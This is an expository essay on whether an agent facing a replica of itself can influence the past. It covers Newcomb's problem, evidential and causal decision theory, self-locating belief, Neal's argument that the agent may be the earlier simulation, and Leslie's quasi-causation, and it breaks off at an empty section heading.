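# Can an agent that may be an earlier or later copy of itself influence the past?

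## The question, the standard cases and the terms

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the consequences. Nearly all of it assumes that a choice can affect the future but not the past. A small family of problems challenges that assumption. In each, the agent knows that something else goes through the same decision, often at an earlier time. Since 1969, philosophers have disagreed about whether the agent's choice affects what that other thing did, and about whether the agent should choose as if it does.

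In the simplest of these problems, the two-run case, a predictor starts up a perfect replica of the agent at nine in the morning. The replica is a person, program or model that responds to the same inputs exactly as the agent does. It is in a room with two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one, and it may take either the opaque box alone or both. At ten the predictor prepares the agent's opaque box, putting in $1,000,000 if the replica took the opaque box alone and nothing if it took both. At noon the agent enters a room just like the first and faces the same choice. Every input is identical, including the time shown on any clock in the room, so the agent cannot tell from what it sees which of the two occasions, or runs, it is in.

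By noon the opaque box has either held the million or been empty for two hours, and nobody will touch it again before the agent chooses. Whichever choice the agent makes, it can be certain that the replica made the same one at nine. Only two histories fit the set-up. Either the replica and the agent each take only the opaque box and the agent collects $1,000,000, or they each take two boxes and the agent collects $1,000. What, if anything, can the agent at noon do about what happened at nine?

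### Newcomb's problem and the twins

The two-run case is a special form of Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The general version does not specify how the predictor works, only that it is reliable and has already acted on its prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the payoffs as follows.

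| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Decision theorists call this dominance, meaning that one act does better than the other in every state the world might be in. But a reliable predictor makes the top-left and bottom-right cells far likelier than the other two, and between those two cells, taking only the opaque box pays $999,000 more. Nozick found that almost everyone he asked thought the answer was obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it was; Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem* quotes the remark. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020 still show a split among 1,071 philosophers, with 31% leaning towards one box, 39% towards two, and another 31% answering in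 some other way. Among the 48 decision theorists in the same survey, 21% chose one box and 73% chose two, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. That group is small, and its majority view could be wrong, but the figures do show that within the field the burden of persuasion is on those who would take one box.

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) argues that a prediction need not be made in advance, as long as the agent's act has no causal effect on whether the million is there. The process that could warrant the prediction might take place before, during or after the choice. Lewis thought the best such process was to make a replica of the agent, put it in a replica of the agent's predicament and watch what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, provided that it matches the agent in the respects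 that bear on the decision.

The most readily available replica, he added, is another person in the same position, which gives the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners in separate rooms may each take $1,000 or decline it, and each also receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other declines. If both decline, each gets $1,000,000; if both take, each gets $1,000; if only one takes, that one gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the four payoffs in the table above, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction. If the prisoners are twins who think alike and know it, each can be nearly sure that the other will choose as he does, even though neither can send the other a message.

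Lewis does not specify whether the prisoners choose at the same time or one after the other. If one twin chose yesterday, the other faces the same payoffs and has the same reasons today. The two-run case is close to this sequential version of the dilemma, except that the twin is so exact that its choice cannot differ, and its own winnings are not counted.

### Two rules for choosing

The rival answers come from two ways of working out what an act is worth. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act on whose performance the expected outcome is best. Its standard formula comes from Richard Jeffrey, and the philosopher Brad Armendt states it in this form:

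V(A) = Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | A) × V(A & Cᵢ)

Here A is an act, the Cᵢ are its possible consequences, and P(Cᵢ | A) is the probability the agent gives to Cᵢ on the supposition that it does A. The agent in effect judges how good the news would be if it learned that it had done A.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose expected causal consequences are best. Of its several formulas Lewis's is the shortest:

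EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × U(Kᵢ & A)

Each Kᵢ is a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. Unlike the weights in EDT, P(Kᵢ) is not conditional on the act A, so the agent uses the same probabilities to evaluate every act.

In Newcomb's problem, CDT needs only two dependency hypotheses: the million is there whatever the agent does, or it is missing whatever the agent does. Let q be the probability that it is there. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 × q, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so the agent does so without needing to know q or how accurate the predictor is.

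With these payoffs, EDT's recommendation depends only on the predictor's accuracy. Suppose the predictor is right with probability p whichever way the agent chooses. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − p), since the million is there only if the predictor has erred. One box is better when 2,000,000 × p is greater than 1,001,000, or when p is above 0.5005. If the predictor is right 75% of the time, as in an example from *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), one box is worth $750,000 and two are worth $251,000. In the two-run case, where p is 1, one box is worth $1,000,000 and two are worth $1,000.

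Lewis states the threshold more generally: EDT and CDT recommend different choices once the average reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With these prizes the threshold is barely above one half, so the two rules conflict even when the copy or predictor is rather unreliable. Perfection still matters because it removes two of the four cells from the table and makes it harder to say what the CDT agent is comparing.

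Another standard is the ex ante optimal policy, the plan that does best in expectation when judged before the agent finds itself in the situation. As Cooper and colleagues use the term, this policy in Newcomb's problem is to take one box, and CDT falls short of it. They add a caveat, which the clock times illustrate. At eight in the morning, before the predictor has copied anything, even a follower of CDT would gladly bind itself to taking one box, because doing so would cause the replica to take one box as well. At eleven it would pay nothing to be bound. The two moments differ only in whether the copying has already happened, and much of the dispute is about whether that should matter to a rational agent.

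### Three kinds of dependence

"Influence" covers several relations that usually occur together but can occur separately, as they do with a barometer. Air pressure drops, the needle falls, and some hours later it rains.

The drop in pressure has causal influence on the rain because it helps to bring the rain about through an ordinary chain of causes. The needle has no causal influence on the rain, but there is evidential dependence between them, because someone who learns that the needle has fallen should give rain a higher probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a coin of unknown bias. A toss that lands heads is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but does not cause it to.

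Counterfactual dependence is the relation in which one event would have been different if another had been different. Suppose a barometer's needle falls and then it rains. On the usual reading, it would still have rained if the needle had stayed high, because we imagine the needle stuck or held up and the weather left as it was. But people easily slip into another reading, in which the needle would have stayed high because the pressure had stayed high, and then there would have been no rain. Philosophers call this second kind of conditional "backtracking", since it reasons from a supposed event to what must have happened before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) gives a similar example. Severe frost in the night covers a lake with ice, and it seems correct to say that if there had been no ice this morning, there would have been no severe frost, although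 the ice did not cause the frost.

Everyone agrees that in the two-run case the evidential dependence is total and no ordinary chain of causes runs from noon back to nine. They disagree about whether the replica would have taken both boxes at nine if the agent had taken both at noon. The answer depends on whether the conditional is read with backtracking, and this affects what CDT recommends. An early version of CDT, which Robert Stalnaker proposed in a letter to Lewis in 1972, uses such conditionals in its formula. It weights each state by the probability that the state would obtain if the agent performed the act. Stalnaker read the conditionals without backtracking, so the prediction stays the same whatever the agent does, and the formula favours taking two boxes. If they are read with backtracking, the same formula favours taking one.

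A defender of taking two boxes can compare the agent and its replica to two barometers in one house. Both respond to a common source, which for the agent and replica is their shared design, and holding up one needle does not lift the other. The comparison works up to a point, but someone can reach in from outside and hold a barometer's needle while the pressure falls, and the agent cannot act on its own decision from outside. The replica already thought at nine o'clock of any last-minute trick the agent thinks of at noon. The agent therefore cannot, by choosing, carry out the usual test for telling a cause from a mere sign, which is to interfere with one thing and see whether the other follows. This does not show that the noon choice influences the nine o'clock one.

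### Not knowing what time it is

The agent in the two-run case may know the whole timetable and still not know whether it is now nine or noon. A belief that it is nine, or that it is noon, would be a self-locating belief, which is a belief about who, where or when one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes a person who has a complete map of the world but does not know where to put the "you are here" arrow. It also reports Lewis's example of two gods, one who lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and another who lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know every fact about their world, so they have nothing more to learn about it, but neither knows which of the two he is.

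Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, defends a principle of indifference for how an agent should divide its belief between exact duplicates it might be. A man who learns that someone has made a duplicate of him should be as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is the original. In the two-run case, the agent should therefore assign probability one half to being the nine o'clock run and one half to being the noon run. This assumes that the replica can have beliefs, which a column of figures on paper presumably cannot.

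The problem is harder when the number of runs depends on something the agent does not know. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga (2000) popularized in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the Monday waking. She knows the setup. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

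One rule, halfing, keeps the prior probability of each world and divides it among the runs in that world, so heads has probability 1/2 and the two tails wakings share the other 1/2. The other rule, thirding, weights each world by the expected number of runs in it. In a thousand repetitions of the experiment, Beauty would wake about 500 times after heads and about 1,000 times after tails, so a third of her wakings would follow heads.

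| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The case for halfing is that Beauty learns nothing on waking. She was certain beforehand that she would wake, and the coin was fair, so her confidence in heads should stay at one half. Elga's case for thirding has two steps. First, if she learns that the coin landed tails, Monday and Tuesday feel the same to her and the same facts about the world are true on both, so she should think the two days equally likely. Tails-and-Monday is therefore as probable as tails-and-Tuesday. Second, if she instead learns that it is Monday, her confidence in heads should be one half, because the researchers could just as well wake her on Monday before tossing the coin, and a fair coin that has not been tossed should get a probability of one half for heads. Heads-and-Monday is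 therefore as probable as tails-and-Monday. The three possibilities are equally probable, so each has a probability of one third.

A halfer has to reject the second step, and the table shows the consequence. If Beauty starts from the halfing numbers, learns that it is Monday and updates in the ordinary way, her probability for heads becomes 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3, for a toss that may still be to come. Thirding also has an awkward result, which Elga accepts. On Sunday Beauty already knows that on Monday she will rationally hold a different opinion about the coin, without having learned anything about the world in between.

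The dispute over the rules doesn't affect the two-run case, because there are two runs whatever the agent chooses, and both rules divide belief evenly between runs in the same world. The rules give different answers when a predictor runs the replica only sometimes, or runs it many times.

### Changing the past and making a difference to it

No position in this debate claims that the agent changes the past, in the sense that the box was empty at eleven and an act at noon made it full at eleven. That would be a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on backward causation distinguishes changing the past, which would make it different from what it was, from influencing it, which would make it what it was. The same distinction applies to the future. A person who makes breakfast tomorrow makes tomorrow what it will be, but she doesn't replace an existing tomorrow without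 breakfast. If an act at noon makes any difference to what happened at nine, it does so by influencing it. The question is whether what the replica did at nine depends, in a sense that should guide choice, on what the agent does now.

Even this weaker idea faces an objection, the philosopher Max Black's bilking argument of 1956. Black suggested waiting until the supposed effect has happened and then preventing the supposed cause. An agent might look into the opaque box at eleven, find the million, and then deliberately take both boxes. But looking would give the agent an input that the replica did not have at nine, so the two would no longer be in the same situation. The case works only while the agent does not know what its replica did.

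Four views of the agent's position at noon follow from different answers to these questions.

1. The agent may itself be the replica at nine, in which case its choice leads to the filling of the box by ordinary causation, forwards in time.
2. By acting as it does, the agent ensures that its replica acted likewise, without causing it to, a relation that John Leslie (1991) calls quasi-causation.
3. Both runs carry out a single computation, and the agent should choose as if fixing the output of that computation wherever it runs, which is the rule of functional decision theory (FDT).
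4. Nothing that the agent does at noon has any influence on what happened at nine, so it should take both boxes however exact the replica, as Lewis held.

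## First view: the agent may be the earlier copy

In the two-run case, an agent that cannot tell whether it is nine or noon does not know whether the predictor has already filled the opaque box or will fill it in an hour. On the first view, this uncertainty gives an agent that follows CDT a reason to take one box, even if CDT's formula stays the same and effects never come before their causes.

On this view, the predictor can be right nearly every time only by simulating the agent's thinking in detail. The simulation must also have the same evidence as the agent, or their reasoning would diverge. So nothing the agent sees or remembers can rule out that it is the simulation, running at nine. If it is, the predictor will observe its choice and fill the box accordingly at ten. The agent's choice would then affect whether the box contains the million through ordinary causation, which CDT takes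 into account.

### The arithmetic

Let p be the probability that the agent gives to being the earlier run, and suppose that in either run it wants the noon run to end up with as much money as possible. If it is the earlier run, taking one box makes the noon run $1,000,000 richer than taking two would. If it is the noon run, taking one box costs it $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box is therefore

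p × $1,000,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000

This is positive when 1,001,000 × p is greater than 1,000, or when p exceeds 1/1001.

| Probability of being the earlier run | Expected gain from taking one box |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 |
| 1/1001 | $0 |
| 1/100 | $9,010 |
| 1/10 | $99,100 |
| 1/2 | $499,500 |

A one-in-a-thousand chance that the agent is the earlier run is just enough, with an expected gain of one dollar.

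### What the agent influences

Suppose the agent gives each run a probability of one half and takes one box both times. At nine, its act causes the predictor to put the million in the box. At noon, its act only causes it to leave without the extra $1,000. The noon choice has no influence on the nine o'clock choice or on the contents of the box, just as a defender of taking both boxes would say. When the agent chose at noon, it did not know that it was in the later run, where its choice could no longer affect the contents.

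On this view, the agent can affect how the box is filled only if it is the earlier copy, because the box has already been filled when the later copy chooses. As Cooper and colleagues point out, an agent in this position can influence either the prediction or its own physical choice, but never both. They contrast this with accounts on which a single decision affects both. Someone who holds the first view therefore denies that a later copy influences the past, but still recommends taking one box.

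### Where the idea came from

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) finds it strange that Lewis and several others proposed prediction by replica without seeming to notice that the person choosing might be the replica.

In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2005) wanted to collect the million in Newcomb's problem and still believe that the future does not affect the past. He reconciled the two by supposing that he might be the predictor's simulation. When a reader suggested that quantum randomness would make even an exact copy choose differently, he replied that the paradox would still arise if the predictor knew the quantum state of the brain.

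Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, took up the idea the following year in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), as part of a long argument about Sleeping Beauty and similar puzzles. Cooper and colleagues also credit Taylor (2016). In 2024 they used the argument, with its figure of $499,500, as the starting point for their own work on self-locating belief. Neal returned to the idea in August 2026 with the fullest treatment so far.

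### Neal's analysis of simulated thought

Neal would take both boxes against a predictor that relies on statistics about people who resemble the agent, which can give moderate accuracy. But he thinks statistics could never give an accuracy of, say, 0.9999, because a person's choice may depend on whether a certain memory happens to come to mind or whether a pencil lead breaks during a calculation. To foresee such things, the predictor would have to scan the person's brain and body, model the room, and run the simulation faster than real life so that it could fill the box before the person starts to deliberate.

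Classical physics would in principle allow a perfect simulation of a human being. Quantum physics rules it out, because nobody can duplicate a physical state without disturbing it. A good simulation might still be possible if thinking depends only on coarse features of the brain, but no one knows whether it does. Neal guesses that a predictor could in principle create a conscious being much like the person, but that for some people this being would quite often choose differently. Programs are much easier to replicate, because engineers design digital computers to allow exact copying. The perfect replica in the two-run case is therefore realistic only for programs, which Neal sets aside because he is asking how human beings should decide.

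These are his payoffs to the noon run, restated for the two-run case. Each column is a situation the agent might be in when it chooses.

| | It is noon; the earlier run took one box | It is noon; the earlier run took two | It is nine; the noon run will take one box | It is nine; the noon run will take two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
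| Gain from one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Taking both boxes no longer dominates, because it is better only in the two noon columns. The gain from taking one box depends on which run the agent is, not on what the other run does. A follower of CDT can therefore ignore the predictor's accuracy and average the bottom row over the two runs, which gives an average gain of $499,500 from taking one box.

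EDT also favours one box, by $999,000 × R, where R is the accuracy. When R is close to one, this is about twice the CDT figure, because CDT counts the effect of only one of the two runs, whereas EDT also counts the evidence that the other run has probably done the same. Since both rules recommend one box, Neal concludes that considering a nearly perfect predictor cannot help anyone decide between them. Many people feel strongly that they should take one box against such a predictor, but he thinks this feeling does not support EDT, because a follower of CDT can share it.

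In Newcomb's original problem, the agent knows that the box was filled before it chose. Neal's agent doesn't know this, so he may seem to have changed the problem. Neal replies that anyone who insists the agent must know this should conclude that Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor cannot exist.

### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor whose simulations are imperfect might run several of them and go by the majority. Neal works through the case of three. He supposes that the agent can randomise, and that every run, simulated or real, takes one box with the same probability x. The chance that at least two of the three simulations take one box is

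q = 3x²(1 − x) + x³

and the real agent can expect $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − x). The best value of x turns out to be about 0.99983 rather than 1. It is worth $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always taking one box. A stray two-boxing in one simulation does little harm, because the other two nearly always outvote it, while a stray two-boxing by the real agent earns $1,000.

An agent inside the situation arrives at the same probability. It has a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case one box costs it $1,000. It has a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, and then its choice matters only if the other two simulations split, which happens with probability 2x(1 − x). The gain from one box is therefore

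−(1/4) × $1,000 + (3/4) × 2x(1 − x) × $1,000,000

This sum is zero when x is about 0.99983. If x is slightly above or below that value, the agent has a reason to move it back.

Neal takes the result to refute the idea that the real and simulated agents are one person who must always make one choice. The expression also reveals a larger difficulty than the loss of eight cents, since the gain is −$250 when x is 0. If the agent is convinced that all its other runs will take both boxes, CDT recommends taking both, because no single simulation can change the majority. Every run then takes both, and the real agent collects $1,000. With three simulations, CDT's recommendation therefore depends on what the agent initially expects of its other runs, whereas with one simulation CDT recommends one box whatever the agent expects.

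### Newcomb insurance

The same difficulty appears in the philosopher Arif Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening anything, the agent must bet on the prediction. A bet that the predictor was right wins $25 or loses $75. A bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The predictor is right more than 75% of the time, so the first bet is better.

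| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet that it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take two, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take two, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose first that the agent does not suspect it is a simulation. The last plan beats the first by $50 in both columns, and the second beats the third by $50 in both, so CDT rejects the two plans that bet that the predictor is right. If the agent leans towards the remaining plan that takes two boxes, it comes to think that the predictor probably expected this, which makes taking one box look better. But once it leans towards one box, two boxes look better again for the same reason. When the time comes to bet, it will want to bet that the predictor was right, but neither remaining plan allows this.

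Neal imagines giving this agent a button that switches its provisional choice, and a timer that stops at a moment the agent cannot foresee. The agent keeps pressing the button, so its final choice is effectively random. If nobody can predict that choice, the predictor will be right only half the time, and a bet on its accuracy will lose money. Neal infers that only a predictor able to simulate the agent's every hesitation could set up the problem.

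With such a predictor, the agent may be the simulation, which changes the expected values. Suppose the agent expects its other run to take one box and bet that the predictor was right. Following the same plan is then worth $125, averaged over the simulated and real runs. Taking one box and betting that the predictor was wrong is worth $100, and the two plans that take both boxes are worth $50 and −$25. The first plan is the only one the agent can settle on without regretting it, so CDT agrees with EDT.

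The agreement is less secure if the transparent box contains some money. With $40 there, the agent could also settle into a random mixture of the two plans that bet against the predictor, worth $99.50. Following a proposal by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, Neal chooses the stable option with the higher value, which is still the $125 plan. The same policy would let the agent with three simulations get more than $1,000. But the policy is an addition to CDT, because Lewis's formula only identifies the best act given the agent's current beliefs. Neal also doubts that anyone could accurately simulate the agent's wavering between plans, because even a tiny error might grow until it changed the outcome.

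### Does a prediction have to be a conscious copy?

The first reader to comment on Aaronson's post objected that the solution works only if predicting someone requires emulating them completely. A predictor might instead use a person's genes, or observe many similar people, and nobody facing such a predictor has reason to suspect that they are the emulation. Neal replies that these methods are never accurate enough to produce the near-certainty that makes taking one box so attractive. If he is right, the first view covers the cases with the strongest intuitions, but it doesn't support taking one box against a predictor that is right 80% of the time without a complete emulation.

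People may also take one box for reasons other than suspecting that they are simulated. A player might go through many practice rounds with toy money, choosing by whim, by counting the letters in a sentence or by changing their mind at the last second, and find the box full every time they take it alone. By the end, most players would expect taking one box to bring the million, whether or not they had ever thought about simulations. The argument could still be sound even if it persuades few people. The example also partly supports Neal's claim about what near-perfect accuracy requires, because it would be hard to explain how a predictor could anticipate so many arbitrary methods of choosing without simulating the player.

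Neal assumes functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. Someone who rejects functionalism can hold that even a complete simulation has no experiences. He can then reason that because he is conscious, he must be the real agent and should take both boxes. Neal thinks that such a person should treat the simulation like any other statistical predictor. But whether or not the simulation is conscious, it goes through the same steps as the person and outputs the same conclusion, so he will find the box empty even if he is right that he is the real agent.

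Cooper and colleagues consider a weaker requirement. If the agent is sure that something will act exactly as it does, perhaps it should treat that thing as a copy of itself, however the thing works internally. This would extend the argument to predictors that never run a simulation. It would also mean that the agent should take seriously that it might be an entry in a ledger, and it is hard to say what being one would mean.

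Neal asks whether two computers running the same program with the same inputs contain two conscious beings or one. If they contain two, he asks whether a single machine that performs every operation twice to catch errors also contains two. If they contain one, he asks whether a barely visible difference in colour between the two artificial rooms would be enough to make a second. If the two runs contain only one being, the agent is not in one run rather than the other, and p does not measure anything.

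### How likely is it that one is the copy?

Neal sets p at one half. The main argument for even odds comes from Elga, whose leading example is Dr. Evil, a villain about to destroy the Earth from a fortress on the moon. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the fortress. The duplicate is reading the same message at the same moment, and the Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. By Elga's principle of indifference, Dr. Evil should consider himself equally likely to be the original or the duplicate, so he should surrender.

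A second example, about time, is closer to the two-run case. O'Leary is locked in the trunk of his car. He knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at one, he remembers no earlier waking, but this gives him no reason to think it is one o'clock, since he would remember none at two either.

To get from uncertainty to even odds, Elga adds a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Researchers toss it while a man named Al sleeps, and they duplicate him however it lands. When Al wakes, he should give heads a probability of 10%. That should stay at 10% if he learns that he is Al, because the toss made no difference to the copying. The controversial claim is that it should also be 10% if he learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. If all this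 is right, he should think he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate, with a probability of 45% for each of the two tails cases and 5% for each of the two heads cases.

Elga defends the controversial claim with a variant in which only one of the two men wakes, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. He argues that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, so he should remain 10% confident that it landed heads. One might object that the man remembers being Al and should trust his memory. But then whoever woke would be confident of heads however the coin had landed, and Al could foresee this the night before.

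Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) argue that the reasoning is circular, because Elga's treatment of this last variant is justified only for someone who already accepts even odds. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects more generally that principles of this kind confuse uncertainty with risk, treating ignorance of the odds as knowledge that they are even, and that they lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases.

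The first view does not need 50-50 odds, because taking one box is the better choice whenever p is above 1/1001. A critic who disputes the odds to defend taking two boxes would have to show that the agent can justifiably be more than 99.9% confident that it is noon, on evidence it would also have at nine. Weatherson's objection is different, because an agent that refuses to assign any probability when it is ignorant has no value of p to put in the formula.

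Elga is uneasy about one consequence of his principle. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same state of mind as him and facing torture if they surrender. The Force could have responded with thousands more, and the fate of the Earth would depend on who could make the most brains. It is harder to reverse the verdict this way in the two-run case. Extra runs whose choices affect no money reduce the probability that the agent is the nine o'clock run and the probability that it is the noon run by the same proportion, so taking one box is still better. The verdict changes only if there are more than a thousand noon runs to the one at nine, each noon run can win the extra $1,000, and only one of them can win the million.

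### Does the copy care who gets the money?

Dr. Evil can be entirely selfish and still have reason to surrender, because he may be the duplicate, who would suffer the torture. In the two-run case, the earlier run gains nothing by filling the box, because the noon run collects the money and the earlier run may well cease to exist soon after choosing. If the agent cares only about the run it is, its choice matters to it only if it is the noon run. At even odds, taking one box then has an expected value $500 lower than taking two, so CDT recommends taking two.

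Neal considers this attitude unrealistic and perhaps incoherent. The simulated person has nearly the same thoughts as the real one and can never be sure he isn't the real one, so it would be bizarre to have no sympathy for him. Neal adds that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not at all about people very like him, would have to stop caring about his own future, and every decision is about the future.

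A defender of the selfish agent can reply that decision theory normally takes an agent's wants as given and covers how best to pursue them. A person can care about his own future, which develops from his present, without caring about a duplicate with a separate life. Neal's argument shows that CDT recommends taking one box to agents with a certain kind of concern for others, but it leaves open whether selfish agents should do the same.

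Very little concern is needed, however. Let c be the value that the agent, if it is the earlier run, places on a dollar for the noon run, compared with a value of 1 for a dollar that it receives itself. The gain from one box becomes

p × c × $1,000,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000

At even odds, this is positive whenever c is greater than 1/1000. The agent only needs to value a dollar for the noon run more than a tenth of a cent for itself.

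The prisoner's dilemma between exact twins is a harder case, because both twins are paid, and each one's million depends on the other's declining the $1,000. Suppose that each wants money only for himself and neither knows which twin he is. Whichever he is, taking the $1,000 makes him $1,000 richer and has no effect on his own million. CDT therefore still recommends taking it, and two twins who follow CDT end up with $1,000 each. The uncertainty would help only if both cared about the same twin, for instance the original. If each were equally likely to be either twin, declining would then be worth $499,500 more than taking the $1,000, as in the two-run case.

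Suppose one twin wears a blue hat and the other a red one, and both know who has which. Neither can then think that he might be the other. But if their choices still almost always match, the reason many people see for declining the money is as strong as before. Neal would not count this against his view in ordinary cases, since he thinks people who merely resemble each other should take the money. Those who are sure that near-identical twins should decline need a reason other than the possibility of being the other twin.

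### When the agent learns which run it is

Suppose a sign lights up in the noon room, from which the agent learns that it is the later run. Its probability of being the earlier run drops to zero, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. But if the sign stays dark at nine, the two runs no longer have the same inputs. An earlier run that knows about the sign can infer from the unlit sign that it is nine o'clock, and it takes one box so that the predictor will put in the million. The noon run then takes both boxes and collects $1,001,000, and the predictor is wrong.

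Neal describes a natural version in which the simulation is good enough to be conscious but has flaws that the simulated person can spot. A person in this situation should take one box if they see the flaws and both boxes if they don't. Neal notes that the predictor will then not be very accurate. The agent's uncertainty and the predictor's success both depend on the two runs looking alike from the inside.

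The predictor could keep its accuracy by lighting the sign in both rooms. If the agent knows this, it learns nothing from the sign, and p stays at one half. If the agent wrongly believes that the sign is always accurate, it will be certain in each run that it is noon and will take both boxes, and the real agent will get $1,000.

The agent might also hope to find out which copy it is by opening the box. When Aaronson restated his solution in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, a reader asked what the simulated person would find inside. The simulated person would see the contents only after choosing, too late for them to affect the choice. Another reader pointed out that the predictor has what it needs by then and could end the simulation.

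In an intermediate case, the sign always lights at noon and lights at nine with probability m. An agent that starts from even odds and then sees the light should give probability m/(1 + m) to being the earlier run. This is greater than 1/1001 whenever m is greater than 1/1000. If the sign lights falsely on one morning in 500, an agent that reads "you are the later run" should be about 99.8% sure that the message is true, but on this view it should still take one box, for an expected gain of about $998.

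## Second view: an act settles what earlier replicas did

An agent that knows it is noon cannot justify taking one box by saying that it may be the nine o'clock run. Likewise, a selfish twin has no reason to decline the $1,000 merely because he may be the other twin. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, Leslie offers a reason that could apply to both. He argues that an agent guarantees what its replica does by doing the same thing itself. This argument applies even if the agent knows which of the two it is and cares only about its own winnings, as long as the two still respond alike.

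### Two birds and one throw

Leslie imagines crossing a plain and coming to what looks like a gigantic mirror. When he pushes his hand against it, he feels flesh. He concludes that the universe is symmetric and that the other half contains a double of him, identical except that left and right are reversed. The universe must also be fully deterministic, or the double could not have moved exactly as he did. If Leslie throws a stone and kills a bird, his double throws a stone at the same moment and kills another.

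He does not claim to throw two stones, since the double's hand accelerates the second one. When he sees a snake creeping up on the double, he runs because he infers that another snake is creeping up on him. Each of them runs because of his own fear.

Still, Leslie thinks that by deciding to throw, he can make it certain that his double throws. If he threw, the double could not fail to throw too, granted that it really is his double, so his throw would be more than excellent evidence of the double's. He thinks this quasi-causation is just as good as causation for getting things done, so someone who wants a bird killed in the far half of the universe need only kill one in the near half.

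This is a claim of counterfactual dependence without causal influence. As with the barometer, its truth depends on what we hold fixed. If we imagine only Leslie's arm moving differently, the universe stops being symmetric and the double does nothing new. Leslie holds the symmetry fixed, so the double's arm moves differently too. Someone who knows that the universe is symmetric should certainly hold the symmetry fixed when predicting what will accompany a throw. Leslie and Lewis disagree about whether he should also do so when judging what his throw would achieve.

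### Backwards quasi-causation

In Leslie's version of Newcomb's problem, he has faced the two boxes twenty thousand times, and a Professor Laplace has predicted every choice correctly, even though Leslie often chose as randomly as he could at the last moment. If taking one box really caused the earlier prediction, nobody would be puzzled about what to do. Leslie finds such backwards causation too strange to accept, and explains the professor's success by backwards quasi-causation instead.

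The professor has a computer model of Leslie and of everything around him that could affect his choice, including the boxes. The model runs faster than Leslie, so it chooses before he does. The steps in the two-run case are as follows.

1. By taking the opaque box alone at noon, the agent quasi-causes its replica to have done so at nine.
2. The replica's choice causes the predictor to put in the million at ten.
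3. The agent opens the box and collects the money.

The first step is the only one that runs backwards in time and the only one that isn't causal. The net gain from taking one box is $999,000, the same as on EDT and twice the first view's figure, because on this view a single choice settles what happens in both runs.

The replica's own earlier states caused it to choose as it did at nine. Leslie sees no conflict, because an event can have both causes and any number of quasi-causes. He gives the example of several colonels, out of contact with one another, who all refuse a disgusting order. Their military training, or the decency that survived it, caused each refusal. Each colonel also quasi-caused the others to refuse, and he could be confident of doing so only because they had so much in common.

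Quasi-causation avoids a problem with real backward causation because it involves no causal link between noon and nine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real backward causation requires the future to be as real as the present, since a future event must exist to cause anything now. Anyone who thinks that only the present exists, or only the past and present, must therefore reject it. Leslie mentions a similar worry that the past may no longer be there to act upon. Quasi-causation requires only two systems of the same kind that respond to the same inputs at different times.

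### How alike must the replica be?

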